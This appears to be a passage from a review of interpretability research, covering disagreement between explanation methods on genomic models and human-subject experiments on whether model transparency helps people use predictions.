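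The team then trained three genomic models to predict where five transcription factors bind to DNA, and applied five post hoc explanation methods to each model. The methods often gave different explanations for the same prediction. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4, and even the most similar pair shared only about 13 of their 20 most important positions.

They also compared the explanations with binding sites known from experiments. For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive binding pattern, the typical overlap was more than half. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero with every method, although the models predicted binding reasonably well. These two factors bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model can predict binding from that mix without locating the site.

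Good examples are easy to find even when an explanation method usually fails. If a method hit the true site in only 5% of 1,800 sequences, a researcher would still have 90 convincing pictures to choose from. The number of failures and the number of hits expected by chance matter as much as the number of successes. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend comparing several methods, including random explanations as controls, and reporting results for all test cases.

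None of their models was a kernel model, and an explicit kernel formula would avoid some of the disagreement about what the model computes. But the formula would not make a familiar feature better evidence, so the plausible feature rankings from xRFM have the same weakness. The finding about electric charge in the AAV2 virus shell is stronger because the researchers checked it against the raw data.

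### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether transparency helps people use a model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two or eight inputs, and people either saw its coefficients or did not. The two-input and eight-input versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

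People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. However, they did not follow those predictions more closely than others followed the eight-input model, whose workings were hidden. Following the two-input model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

Transparency made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and therefore overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this excessive price than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among participants who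 saw a note pointing out unusual apartments. People also corrected the mistake more often in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. How people use a model when making a decision may therefore matter as much as the model's form.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared black-box and interpretable models on two public-policy tasks: identifying students at risk of failing and identifying expensive houses for tax inspection. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first task and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Each person worked with a black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP) and an interpretable model (a linear regression or decision tree). For each model, participants had to predict the output for one case and name that model's most important input overall.

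Black boxes and interpretable models did not differ significantly on either question, and people found the interpretable models more confusing. With decision trees, many people chose the input at the top of the tree as the most important even when it was not.

These results are weaker evidence for black boxes than they may seem. Every participant saw a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, so even the black box without SHAP came with an explanation. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misread the second question as being about the case in front of them. Each group gave about 160 answers, one per person, so each success rate is uncertain by up to eight percentage points.

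The best black box and the best interpretable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy on both tasks. But inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses. Of the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85% were truly expensive for the black box and 78% for the interpretable model. On the student task, the two models tied on this measure.

Later work gives no simple rule about how much to show people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 people who learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. An uninformative heat map made them worse at this than no explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a study in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied, and another in which participants preferred too many explanations to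 too few. It also cites a survey that found explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tests whether people are less reluctant to use an additive model if they can see its curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) looks for ways to match users with one of several additive models that are equally accurate but look different. Such tests are needed because, as *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out, much of the literature assumes that people can understand any one-input curve once they see it plotted.

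None of the user studies described here tested a kernel or spectral model. The work on additive models is relevant to additive kernels, whose curves look much the same to a reader. But it provides little evidence on whether a doctor can use a weighted list of similar patients, or whether an engineer can use a table of eigenvalues.
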